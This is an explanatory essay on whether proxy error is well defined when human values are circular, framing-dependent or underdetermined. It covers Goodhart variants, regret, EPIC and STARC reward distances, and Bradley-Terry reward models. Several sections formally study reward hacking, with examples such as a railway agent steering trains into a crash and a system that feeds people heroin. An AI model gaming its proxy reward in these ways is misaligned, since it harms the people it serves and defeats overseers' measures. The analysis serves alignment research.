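# Whether Proxy Error Is Well-Defined When Human Values Are Inconsistent or Underdetermined

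## What proxy error is and what its definition assumes

Proxy error is the gap between what an artificial intelligence (AI) system optimises and what people value. Developers cannot write down everything people care about, so they give the system a proxy, or stand-in, that a computer can score, such as a reward, a rating, or a model that predicts human ratings. The target is whatever someone compares the proxy with when stating its error. Proxies are much older than AI. The philosopher Neth gives familiar examples in *Against Proxy Optimization*, such as measuring test scores when people care about education, or counting steps when they care about health.

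In AI, the proxy often comes from recorded preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will pick, and the chatbot is then trained to give answers that the second model predicts people will pick. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), researchers using such methods treat preferences as a target to infer from behaviour or feedback and then optimise for. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this practice to economics and criticises developers for using preferences in place of values. Whether the target is preferences or values, the system holds a proxy that is supposed to approximate it.

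### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, remark that later writers have extended the idea, perhaps so far that its meaning is ambiguous. Most people know it as the slogan "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," where the "target" is the proxy people aim at. For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which gave them a reason to write more code than a program needed.

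Alignment researchers usually write the proxy as U and the target as V, and treat both as utility functions, which assign higher numbers to better outcomes. By Goodhart's law, U tracks V in the cases people have examined, but a system that searches hard for high U ends up at outcomes where U no longer tracks V.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, explains why a hard search has this effect even when the proxy is unbiased. Suppose five actions are each worth $10, with estimates typically off by $2, and five others are each worth minus $20, with estimates typically off by $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose a bad one about nine times in ten, because a bad action needs an overestimate of only about $33 to beat all five good ones. The highest estimate is usually the result of a large error. A wider search makes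 this worse because more options mean more chances of such an error.

Errors of estimation are one of four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. In the regressional variant, selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, as with the ten actions. In the extremal variant, very high proxy values occur only in unusual conditions, where the old relationship no longer holds. In the causal variant, someone intervenes to raise the proxy, which breaks its link with the goal. In the adversarial variant, other agents with their own goals exploit the proxy. For all four, Manheim and Garrabrant define the goal as a function that gives a real number to every possible state of the system.

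The law describes a tendency with exceptions. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which it holds. Arbital gives one exception in which two quantities follow a joint bell curve and correlate positively, so choosing the highest value of the visible one remains the best way to get a high value of the hidden one. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the effect in small simulated worlds such as grids and branching trees. They drew a "true" reward at random, built proxies at increasing distances from it, and optimised each proxy under increasing pressure. In 19.3 percent of the experiments, the true reward ended below an earlier peak. This figure comes from toy worlds with random rewards, so it is not an estimate for chatbots, but it does show that the effect is common without being universal.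 The experimenters could detect the effect because they had generated the true reward themselves, as a list of numbers, and could look up how much of it each trained system obtained.

### Four plans and one target

A smaller example has the same structure. A system must choose one of four plans.

| Plan | Proxy score (U) | Target value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 |
| B | 7 | 70 |
| C | 9 | 40 |
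| D | 1 | 0 |

From lowest to highest proxy score, the plans are D, A, B and C, and their target values are 0, 100, 70 and 40. The proxy correctly ranks A above D, but from A to B to C, V falls as U rises. Someone who had tested the proxy only on D and A would have no reason to distrust it.

The system picks C, which has the highest proxy score. A standard measure of the damage is regret, the target value of the best available option minus the target value of the option that the proxy selects:

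regret = V(A) − V(C) = 100 − 40 = 60

Neth calls the same quantity "ideal proxy loss". Some other formal measures compare the two functions directly instead of comparing what they select, but regret is the easiest to interpret because it is what people lose by following the proxy.

The first column affects this number only by selecting C. If C's proxy score were 9,000, the regret would still be 60. The rest of the calculation depends on every entry in the second column. We need C's 40 and A's 100, and we also need to know that neither B nor D is worth more than A. If B's entry were missing, B might be worth 300, and we could conclude only that the regret is at least 60.

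### What the second column presupposes

Numbers are ordered, so they can represent only preferences that are ordered too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a utility function can represent someone's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness means that for any two options, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. This is easy to grant for four investment portfolios but harder for mixed goods, such as the encyclopedia's choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Someone may have no view about which is better and still deny that they are equally good. Economists who identify preference with choice avoid the problem, since a person who must choose will choose something. Most philosophers take preference to be a judgement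 that explains the choice, so for them a forced choice can hide the absence of any judgement. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply preference data for AI training must generally pick one of two answers and cannot reply that the two are not comparable.

Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. If a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then V(A) must exceed V(B), V(B) must exceed V(C), and V(C) must exceed V(A), which is impossible. The regret of choosing C is then undefined, because the "best available option" in the definition does not exist.

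The definition also assumes, usually without stating it, that the ranking stays the same when the same options are described in different words. Tversky and Kahneman, in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, call this invariance and consider it so basic that theorists assume it without listing it among their axioms. They also report a study in which people violated it. Respondents chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer using identical statistics, presented to one group as survival rates and to another as death rates. In the first group, 18 percent chose radiation, compared with 44 percent in the second, and experienced physicians were no less susceptible than patients. If V stands for what people prefer, its ranking of these two treatments can therefore depend on how the statistics are worded.

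Finally, the definition assumes that the values have a scale as well as an order. A ranking of the plans fits the values 100, 70, 40 and 0, but it fits 100, 99, 98 and 0 just as well, and then the regret of C is 2. Decision theorists use lotteries to measure how far apart the plans are. They offer someone a choice between plan B for certain and a gamble that yields A with some probability and D otherwise. If she is indifferent when the chance of A is 70 percent, then B lies 70 percent of the way up from D to A. If the matching figure for C is 40 percent, her answers reproduce the values in the table.

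Even these answers don't fix the zero point or the unit. If D is 10 and A is 210, instead of 0 and 100, the same answers put B at 150 and C at 90, with a regret of 120. Standard utility theory treats the two sets of numbers as the same utility function in different units, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit report the same temperature. A regret of 60 is therefore uninformative without a scale, but on both scales C falls short of the best plan by 60 percent of the distance between the worst plan and the best.

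The choice of unit is a convention for one person but a substantive problem for several, because their preferences do not determine a shared unit. Two people can rank every option and every lottery the same way even though, as the encyclopedia puts it, the top option is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other. A target that adds up their interests therefore needs an agreed way to convert one person's units into the other's. Neth's model explicitly assumes one.

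### Unknown, inconsistent and underdetermined values

A target can be missing from the page in more than one way, and discussions of proxy error often run the cases together.

In the simplest case, the values are definite but unknown. The second column is complete and consistent, but nobody knows its entries. Arbital describes true values V that people try to convey to a machine, and Karwowski and colleagues treat the true reward as fixed even where the designer is uncertain about it. Better evidence helps here. Without it, a researcher can still assign probabilities to candidate columns and calculate an expected regret. A probability of 0.7 on one column is simply the chance that this column is the right one.

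Values are inconsistent when no single ranking fits them. A person's preferences may be circular or reverse when the wording changes, and the members of a group may disagree. More evidence does not remove the inconsistency. A more thorough survey of the lung-cancer respondents would only confirm that their preferences changed with the description.

Underdetermined values involve no contradiction. For example, someone may want both a quiet life and an interesting one, and may never have had to give up either. Plan A offers quiet and plan B offers interest. Suppose that everything about her, including all she has ever done, said or thought, is compatible with both a column that puts A first and a column that puts B first. (Two columns that differ only in zero point and unit do not count as rivals, since they agree on every choice.) Then the facts don't determine which plan she ranks higher.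 A researcher could still give each column a weight of one half, but the weights would be a decision about how much each column should count, rather than degrees of belief about which one is correct.

Mistakes, inconsistent preferences and missing preferences can all produce the same data. Suppose a person picks A over B six times out of ten. She may have a definite preference for A and have slipped four times. She may favour A under one description and B under another. Or she may never have ranked them, and chose only because the form required an answer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* makes the related point that forcing an answer about options that are not comparable can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. A model built to assume a definite V will treat her uneven answers as noise around it, and will report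 values for both A and B with no sign of a problem.

### Undefined gaps and unmeasurable gaps

Proxy error can be well defined even when nobody can measure it. If someone computes the four-plan table and then destroys the second column, the regret of plan C is still 60, even if nobody ever recovers that figure. Julius Caesar likewise had a definite weight on the morning of his death, though nobody may ever know it. But if there are two second columns that disagree about A and C, and no fact makes either of them the target, then the regret has no single value, and even a perfect instrument would not find one.

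A successful measurement does not settle whether proxy error is well-defined either, because it may measure a different gap. A company can check how often its reward model disagrees with human raters on answers held back from training. That error is well-defined because the target is a file of recorded ratings, but whether the ratings express anyone's values is a separate question. Arbital uses a third letter, T, for the formal target that developers specify in the hope that it coincides with V. As a system learns more, its estimate U can get closer to T. In Arbital's example, the developers define human values by reference to human brains, the system eventually scans a brain and resolves all its uncertainty, and feeding people heroin turns out to best satisfy T. U now matches T, so the remaining gap is between T and V, and it counts as an error only if there is a V.

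The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner denies that humans have a true set of values against which inferred values can be checked. He argues that anyone who infers a person's values must first choose what counts as the person and what to do when that person says different things at different times, and that different choices yield different values. His essay *Goodhart: Endgame* concludes that inferred values can only be compared with other inferred values, a picture he calls Relative Goodhart. If he is right, it is unclear what the 60 in the table measures.

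## What each measure of proxy error needs from the target

Regret is one of several measures of proxy error, and the others require more or less of the target. The least demanding measures need only an ordering of outcomes from best to worst. Others also need the differences between values to be meaningful, so that one drop can be twice as large as another. The most demanding need a common scale, on which a proxy score of 0.7 and a target value of 0.7 mean the same thing. Doubts about whether human values are definite can therefore undermine one measure of error and leave another intact.

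### The disagreement rate

The simplest measure counts how often proxy and target differ. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, use it in a model of developers who test an agent before releasing it. The agent passes if

Pr[U(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ β

where x is a random state of the world, with every state equally likely, and β is the highest disagreement rate that the developers tolerate.

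In their example, an agent sets two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. People want both trains to go straight. An unnecessary turn wastes time, and if both trains turn, they crash.

| State | Human value (V) | Agent value (U) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

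The two columns differ in one of the four states, the crash. Cross and colleagues model optimisation as a process that shifts probability towards states with high proxy scores. In one version, the agent multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(kU(x)), where k is its optimising power, then rescales the results to sum to one. If all four states start equally likely, the expected human value falls from 0.5 to about 0.26 at k = 10 and to below 0.01 at k = 50, when a crash is almost certain.

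Adding switches makes a low disagreement rate even less reassuring. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings. An agent that wrongly ranks the worst setting first, but judges all the others correctly, has a disagreement rate below 0.1 percent and still ends up in that setting.

Cross and colleagues prove a version for any finite number N of states. Their first theorem assumes that the human value function is not constant and that no state has a value of 1. Some proxy that leads to the worst state will then pass the test whenever β is at least 1/N. Such a proxy is easy to build by copying the human values and raising the worst state's value to 1. If β is below 1/N, only an exact copy of the human values can pass.

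A second theorem covers human value functions that take at least three different values and assign 1 to m states. The threshold then rises to (m + 1)/N, because the proxy has to lower the value of every perfect state as well as raise the value of the worst one.

All of this depends on a common scale. If an agent's values were exactly half the human values in every state of the railway, it would make the same choices as a perfectly aligned agent, yet the disagreement rate would be three in four. Cross and colleagues avoid this problem by stipulating a calibrated scale for both functions, on which 0 is the worst imaginable outcome and 1 is the best, though no actual state has to reach either end. They say they need this scale because utility functions otherwise have no fixed zero or unit and so cannot be compared directly.

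The stipulation affects the results. Suppose we stretch the human values so that the best state on the railway gets a 1, which gives 1, 0.78, 0.44 and 0. This changes nobody's ranking of the four states or choices among gambles on them. But an agent that gives the crash a 1 now scores crashing and going straight equally, so an optimiser might choose either. To guarantee a crash, the proxy must get two states wrong instead of one. Whether one is enough depends on how far the best state on this railway falls short of the best imaginable outcome, which we cannot infer from preferences among the four states.

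In a second model, Cross and colleagues do not use the calibrated scale. They assume that the human value function V is continuous over a bounded world, and they rescale every value function so that its worst state gets 0 and its best gets 1. A proxy U passes if the probability that it differs from V by more than a tolerance α is below β. However small α and β are, a proxy can pass and still lead to the worst state, because it can match V everywhere except in a thin spike around that state. This version needs only differences between values, but the numbers still depend on which states are included. If we drop the crash from the railway example, the remaining values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 become 1, 0.6 and 0.

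These theorems show that dangerous proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues describe the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating the danger would require a probability distribution over the proxies that training tends to produce, and their model does not include one.

### Regret

Regret requires differences between target values, but the proxy and target don't have to share a scale, because the proxy affects regret only through the option it selects. Karwowski and colleagues also removed the unit in their simulations by rescaling each reward so that the worst available behaviour earned 0 and the best earned 1. They then measured how far the true reward fell from its peak as optimisation continued.

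An ordering of outcomes is enough to tell whether regret is zero when every option has a certain result, because we only have to check whether the system selected a best option. But when results are uncertain, the ordering doesn't always determine which option is best. Suppose the railway agent can either turn train 1 for certain, which is worth 0.4, or use a faulty signal that gives an even chance of the best state and the crash. The gamble is worth 0.45 on average, so it is the better option. If turning train 1 were worth 0.5, the certain option would be better, although the ranking of the four states would be the same. An ordering also doesn't determine how much worse a wrong action is than the best one.

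Regret also depends on which states the agent can reach. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three states A, B, C from best to worst and an agent that has learned the ranking A, C, B. If the agent can reach A, it goes there and regret is zero. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. The learned ranking was wrong in both cases, but a measure that looks only at what the agent selects could not detect the error while A was reachable.

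### Distances between reward functions

One response is to compare the proxy and the target as whole functions. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns each step a number based on the state s, the action a and the next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its return is its expected total reward, usually with a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less.

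The sum of squared differences between two reward functions is a poor measure of the distance between them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a thousand moves it far from the original without changing how it ranks any policies. The measure also places a tiny reward function close to its negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite order.

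Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), a distance between reward functions that ignores differences that cannot affect which policy is best. These include changes of unit, shifts by a constant, and potential shaping. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any function that gives a number to each state. This adds a bonus when the agent enters a state and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so over a long run the total changes only by an amount that depends on where the agent started.

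EPIC first puts each reward function R into a standard form that removes shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters stand for random states and actions, and E is the average over them. If shaping raises the reward for entering the state s′, it lowers the rewards for leaving s′ to match. The formula adds the average of those later rewards, through the term γR(s′, A, S′), so the two changes cancel. The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the standard forms of the proxy and the target over a chosen sample of steps:

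EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance between two reward functions is 0 when they are perfectly correlated and 1 when they are perfectly opposed. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) describes EPIC as unaffected by scale, shift and shaping.

The railway case involves a single choice, so we can ignore shaping and calculate only the second step. The correlation between the two columns is about −0.13 and the distance is about 0.75, which is a much better warning than a disagreement rate of one in four. Doubling all the human values leaves the distance at 0.75, so the two columns need not share a scale. Changing the human values to 0.9, 0.89, 0.88 and 0 preserves their ranking but raises the distance to about 0.90, so the measure needs the relative sizes of the differences between values as well as their ranking.

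Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖V‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖V‖ is the overall size of the target's rewards, and K depends on how well the sample covers the steps that the best policies for U and V take. The distance has no unit, but the limit on regret is in the target's unit because it depends on ‖V‖.

Skalse and colleagues object that this limit compares regret with the wrong thing. A target can contain large rewards even if every policy earns nearly the same return, and then a loss that looks small beside ‖V‖ may be a large share of what was at stake. Their alternative, a family of distances called STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), also removes some differences in how a reward is spread over the possible results of an action, provided that the average is the same. If c is the step that puts a reward function into standard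 form, n a measure of its size, and m a distance, then

STARC distance = m(c(U)/n(c(U)), c(V)/n(c(V)))

This is zero exactly when U and V order all policies in the same way. Write U(π) and V(π) for the returns of a policy π under the proxy and the target. If the proxy scores π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

V(π₁) − V(π₂) ≤ constant × (max V − min V) × STARC distance

where max V and min V are the highest and lowest returns that any policy can earn under the target. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower limit, so a large distance means that the proxy really does favour some seriously worse policy. They also compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. A STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

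"The same ordering of policies" is a stronger requirement than it sounds, because it includes orderings of gambles, as in the case of the faulty signal. A target that provides all of these orderings also has meaningful differences between its values. Neither distance requires the proxy and target to share a unit.

Both distances are symmetric, so a researcher can also use them to compare two learned reward functions without a target. Gleave and colleagues suggest this for realistic tasks, where a true reward function is rarely available, and expect that larger clusters of similar reward functions are more likely to be correct. The distance within a cluster is well-defined and fits Steiner's view that inferred values can only be compared with other inferred values, but calling the cluster correct still requires a target.

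### A yes-or-no test

Researchers call it reward hacking when a system does well on a proxy reward and badly on the true one. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offer a definition with no magnitudes in it. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that

U(π₂) > U(π₁) and V(π₂) < V(π₁)

Some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the target. We need to know only which of two policies is better, not by how much.

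One pair of policies is enough to show that a proxy is hackable. In the railway example, the two policies are to go straight and to crash, and people can rank them without a view on the faulty signal. Showing that a proxy is unhackable requires the target's ordering of every pair of policies, including gambles.

Almost no proxy is unhackable if the system may choose any policy, including policies that act at random. The proxy must order all policies exactly as the target does, or one of the two must give every policy the same return. This is because the return is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each state. Proxy and target are therefore like two tilted planes over the same ground, and unless they tilt in exactly the same direction or one of them is flat, some step goes up one and down the other. Skalse and colleagues found that less trivial unhackable pairs exist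 when the system has only a finite set of policies to choose from.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises this test as too restrictive and adds a complaint about what counts as a proxy. If someone optimised the negative of the true reward, the true reward would fall, but that function was never a reasonable proxy to begin with. The paper therefore considers only proxies that correlate with the target under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it does worse than the reference policy, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes as an inequality. In the notation used here:

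V(best policy for U) < V(reference policy)

The inequality depends only on the order of the two policies. The correlation depends on differences between values, so this definition requires more of the target than the simpler test does.

### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a state of the world as a set of features. People want more of each feature, but limited resources force trade-offs, and the proxy includes only some of the features. In one example, the designers of a recommender system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Optimizing a proxy made of any two of these eventually lowers overall utility.

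Their first theorem shows that if optimisation settles on a final state, every unmentioned feature is at its minimum there. Otherwise, the system could score higher by moving resources from an unmentioned feature to a mentioned one.

Neth illustrates this with two features, x for happiness and y for beauty. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x alone. Neither feature can fall below zero, and resources limit the possible states to those with

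2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Maximizing the proxy pushes x as high as it will go, which gives x ≈ 4.25, y = 0, and a true utility of about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the world starts at (3, 3), but a rise from 4 if it starts at (2, 2).

The regret is about 2.4 from either starting point. Neth defines a second quantity, "actual proxy loss", which compares the final state with the status quo instead of the best state. This loss is 1.75 from the first starting point and −0.25 from the second. Both quantities need differences between values.

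Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a condition that Neth calls Compactness. It requires that, for any level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a closed and bounded set. If this holds and some feature the proxy omits can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push true utility below any given level.

Neth objects that the condition does not guarantee any harm when the feature cannot fall far, as the start at (2, 2) shows. Neth also objects that it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. For example, replacing x + y with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which lies between 0 and 1, preserves the ordering of states. Optimizing the proxy still leads to the same corner, but Compactness fails. So Compactness depends on more than the ordering, though Neth proves that changing the utility function's zero or unit does not affect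 it.

He proposes two other conditions that require less of the target. Minimal Balance requires that in every state with the highest true utility, at least one unmentioned feature is above its minimum. If this holds, optimising the proxy never reaches a best state. The target only has to determine which states are best and doesn't have to order the rest.

Actual Balance compares the outcome with the starting point. It requires that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum at the start, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start. When both conditions hold, optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. The start at (3, 3) satisfies Actual Balance, but the one at (2, 2) does not. Actual Balance needs an ordering of states but not the sizes of the differences between them, and Neth notes that the ordering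 may be incomplete. People have to rank the starting point above certain other states, but they don't have to rank those states against each other.

The S-shaped curve preserves the ordering but changes the size of the loss. In the example starting from (3, 3), the utility of 6 becomes about 0.998 and the utility of 4.25 becomes about 0.986. True utility still falls, but by about 0.012 instead of 1.75. If we have only the ordering, and nothing favours one of these utility functions over the other, we can say that true utility fell but not by how much.

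These results concern the long run, and Neth acknowledges that they don't show how soon the harm arrives. They also cover only proxies that omit a feature. Cross and colleagues extend the model to proxies that include every feature but trade them off at the wrong rates. They assume that the human value function increases with each feature and that the possible states are bounded. An optimiser then ends up on the frontier, where no feature can increase without another decreasing. For any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind leads the optimiser to that point, or as close to it as the possible states allow. In their example, a restaurant agent's proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but the agent ends up producing as many meals as possible with no satisfaction at all. We need only an ordering of the points on the frontier to identify the worst one.

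### The direction of the error

Regret can never be negative, because no option is better than the best one. That is true by definition, and it doesn't tell us whether optimising an imperfect proxy leaves people worse off than before. The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong gave a construction that separates the two matters. Take any proxy U and target V for which optimisation turns out badly, and define a new target:

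V′ = 2U − V

Wherever U and V agree, V′ agrees with them too. Wherever V falls short of the proxy, V′ exceeds it by the same amount.

Suppose an ordinary outcome scores 10 on U, V and V′, while an extreme outcome scores 50 on U, 5 on V and 95 on V′. Moving from the ordinary outcome to the extreme one is a loss if the target is V and a large gain if it is V′. Someone who had examined only ordinary outcomes could not tell V and V′ apart, so the fact that a proxy is imperfect does not determine the direction of its error.

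Cautious proxies behave in a similar way to V′, though V′ may look contrived. If the proxy is the logarithm of the target, each further gain in the target adds less to the proxy, so the real gains outpace the measured ones. Expecting optimisation to do harm therefore depends on some belief about what people value. One such belief is Actual Balance, which is in effect the claim that some of what the proxy leaves out matters so much that losing it would make any state worse than the present one.

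Armstrong's formula subtracts V from 2U, which makes sense only if both are in the same units. His conclusion requires only a ranking of outcomes, because it concerns whether the extreme outcome is better or worse than the ordinary one.

### A target that is definite but unknown

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the target a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely optimise it. They treat the true reward as a random variable between −1 and 1. The randomness represents the agent's ignorance, and the true reward itself is definite. Under their conditions,

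information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [t log₂(t/ε) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − ε))]

Here t is the lowest expected reward that counts as safe, and ε is close to the reward people would get if the agent optimised a reward function unrelated to their values. The third quantity, p, measures how likely a capable agent is to succeed in bringing about the outcome that is easiest to attain. With illustrative values of t = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of another, which makes learning unusually hard. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the number of bits needed is still likely to be enormous.

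The averages in this model need differences between values, but more importantly, the model needs a true reward to have information about. The theorem assumes this target exists and describes how hard it is to find. If the facts about people leave two reward functions equally acceptable, more bits of information can narrow the candidates to those two but no further.

### Which claims survive

The railway shows how much we can still claim as the human values become less definite.

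| Claim | What the target must supply |
|---|---|
| The agent disagrees with people on a quarter of the states | A common scale with the proxy |
| The crash costs 0.9 units of value | Differences between values and an agreed unit |
| Turning only train 1 would cost 56 percent of the distance from worst to best | Differences between values |
| The agent ends in the worst of the four states | A lowest-ranked state |
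| The agent misses the best state | A set of best states |

The disagreement rate, the figure most likely to appear in a test report, is the first measure to stop being well-defined when human values are inconsistent or underdetermined. The most alarming claim, that the agent ends in the worst state, requires only that people rank the crash below everything else. It holds even if they have no view about which train they would rather delay.

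Every claim in the table still depends on at least one stable comparison. If people ranked going straight above the crash after reading one description of the junction but below it after reading another, we could not even say that the agent had chosen badly.

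## Preferences that no single ranking fits

A reward model gives every answer a score, so it always produces a ranking, even if the preferences it learned from do not form one. Circular preferences, changes in wording and disagreements between people each affect the error calculation differently.

### Circular preferences

Most reward models use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

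Pr[a person picks A over B] = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. For a probability of two thirds, A's score must be higher than B's by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three answers. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. To fit all three results, A would have to score 0.69 more than B, B 0.69 more than C, and C 0.69 more than A. No set of scores can do this, because A would then score about 2.08 more than itself.

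The best the model can do is give all three answers the same score. The three score differences have to add up to zero, so bringing one of them closer to 0.69 pushes the others further away, and the model loses more than it gains. With equal scores it predicts one half every time. The cost per comparison is

(2/3) × ln((2/3)/(1/2)) + (1/3) × ln((1/3)/(1/2)) ≈ 0.057 nats

where a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. Someone who knew the true two-thirds figures would still have an average prediction loss of 0.637 nats, because individual answers vary. The reward model's loss is 0.693. Dong and colleagues call this kind of gap the "agreement cost", and neither more data nor a larger network can remove it, since every reward function has the same problem.

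When preferences form a circle, regret is undefined and test accuracy, though still defined, is hard to interpret. A reward model that ranks A above B above C will correctly predict two thirds of the raters' choices on two of the pairs and one third on the other, which averages 56 percent. No ranking does better, although a predictor that did not have to rank the answers could reach 67 percent. A developer who saw only the 56 percent might blame a weak model or careless raters.

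The size of the agreement cost also depends on how finely the model distinguishes answers. If it represents A and C identically, it must give them the same score and predict one half for that pair, when the true figure is one third. Dong and colleagues call this "embedding loss". A richer representation reduces it, but can also expose circles that the cruder one hid. In their experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the representation became finer, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A low agreement cost may therefore mean only that the model cannot distinguish the disputed answers.

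A positive agreement cost also does not prove that there is a circle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each 60 percent of the time. The majorities form a consistent ranking, but a Bradley-Terry model that fits the first two figures predicts 69 percent for the third. In the joke and sushi data, each person rated or ranked the items, so no individual's preferences could be circular, and any circle in the pooled data came from combining different people's preferences.

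### Whether individuals have circular preferences

The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for circular preferences within individuals in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). In one experiment he used five gambles. The first offered $5.00 with a probability of 7/24, and each one after it offered a slightly higher chance of a slightly smaller prize, down to $4.00 with a probability of 11/24. Participants saw the chances as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected people to choose between neighbours by the prize but between the first and last gambles by the chance of winning, which would make their preferences circular.

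People sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Tversky asked each question many times. He counted a participant as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it at least half the time. By this standard, several participants had circular preferences. He had selected the participants in a preliminary session because they seemed likely to show this pattern, so we can't infer from his results how common it is.

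In *Transitivity of preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered his data along with data from more than 20 other studies. They object that circular majorities don't imply circular preferences. A person's ranking may change from one occasion to the next while remaining a proper ranking on each occasion. Suppose she is equally likely to have any of these:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
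- C, A, B

Suppose a person switches between three rankings, using each equally often: A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. She will choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A. No reward function fits this circular pattern, although her preferences are never circular at any one time.

Such a mixture also cannot raise all three probabilities above two thirds. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the three probabilities cannot total more than 2. If each were 70 percent, the total would be 2.1, and at least some of her preferences would have to be circular. Regenwetter and colleagues tested for this excess and found that the data from many of the studies are consistent with transitive preferences.

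Later experiments mostly support the sceptics. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, note that early replications of the gambling task agreed with Tversky but that more recent research has cast doubt on the evidence. According to *Risky decision making*, several recent attempts failed to reproduce his pattern. Individual circles may still occur, but the evidence for them is thin. Circles can arise in pooled data regardless, since three people with the three rankings above are enough to make one.

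The error calculation depends on which of these produced the circle. If her ranking changes from one occasion to the next, regret has a value on each occasion, and a system that selects A makes no error whenever her ranking is A, B, C. If her preferences really are circular, regret is undefined.

One measure of error that works in both cases is "exploitability", the largest average margin by which some fixed mix of answers would beat the system's own output. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) uses this measure. A system that always selects A has an exploitability of one third, because C wins two thirds of comparisons against it and loses one third. Selecting each answer a third of the time gives an exploitability of zero, because nothing beats that mix on average. A training method called Nash learning from human feedback looks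 for such a mix.

Exploitability doesn't require a utility function, so it is still defined when preferences are circular. But it measures only how often people would prefer something else, not how much they lose. A typeface that loses two thirds of its comparisons gets the same score as a medical treatment that loses two thirds of its comparisons.

### Framing effects and preference reversals

In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known framing experiment, reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), people chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. In one group, 72 percent chose a programme that would save 200 people over one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. Only 22 percent of them chose the programme under which 400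 people would die over the one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

If the two groups were alike, at most 22 of the 72 percent would have chosen the certain programme under both versions, so at least half of the respondents would have answered the two versions differently. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) repeated the problem with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at roughly half the original size.

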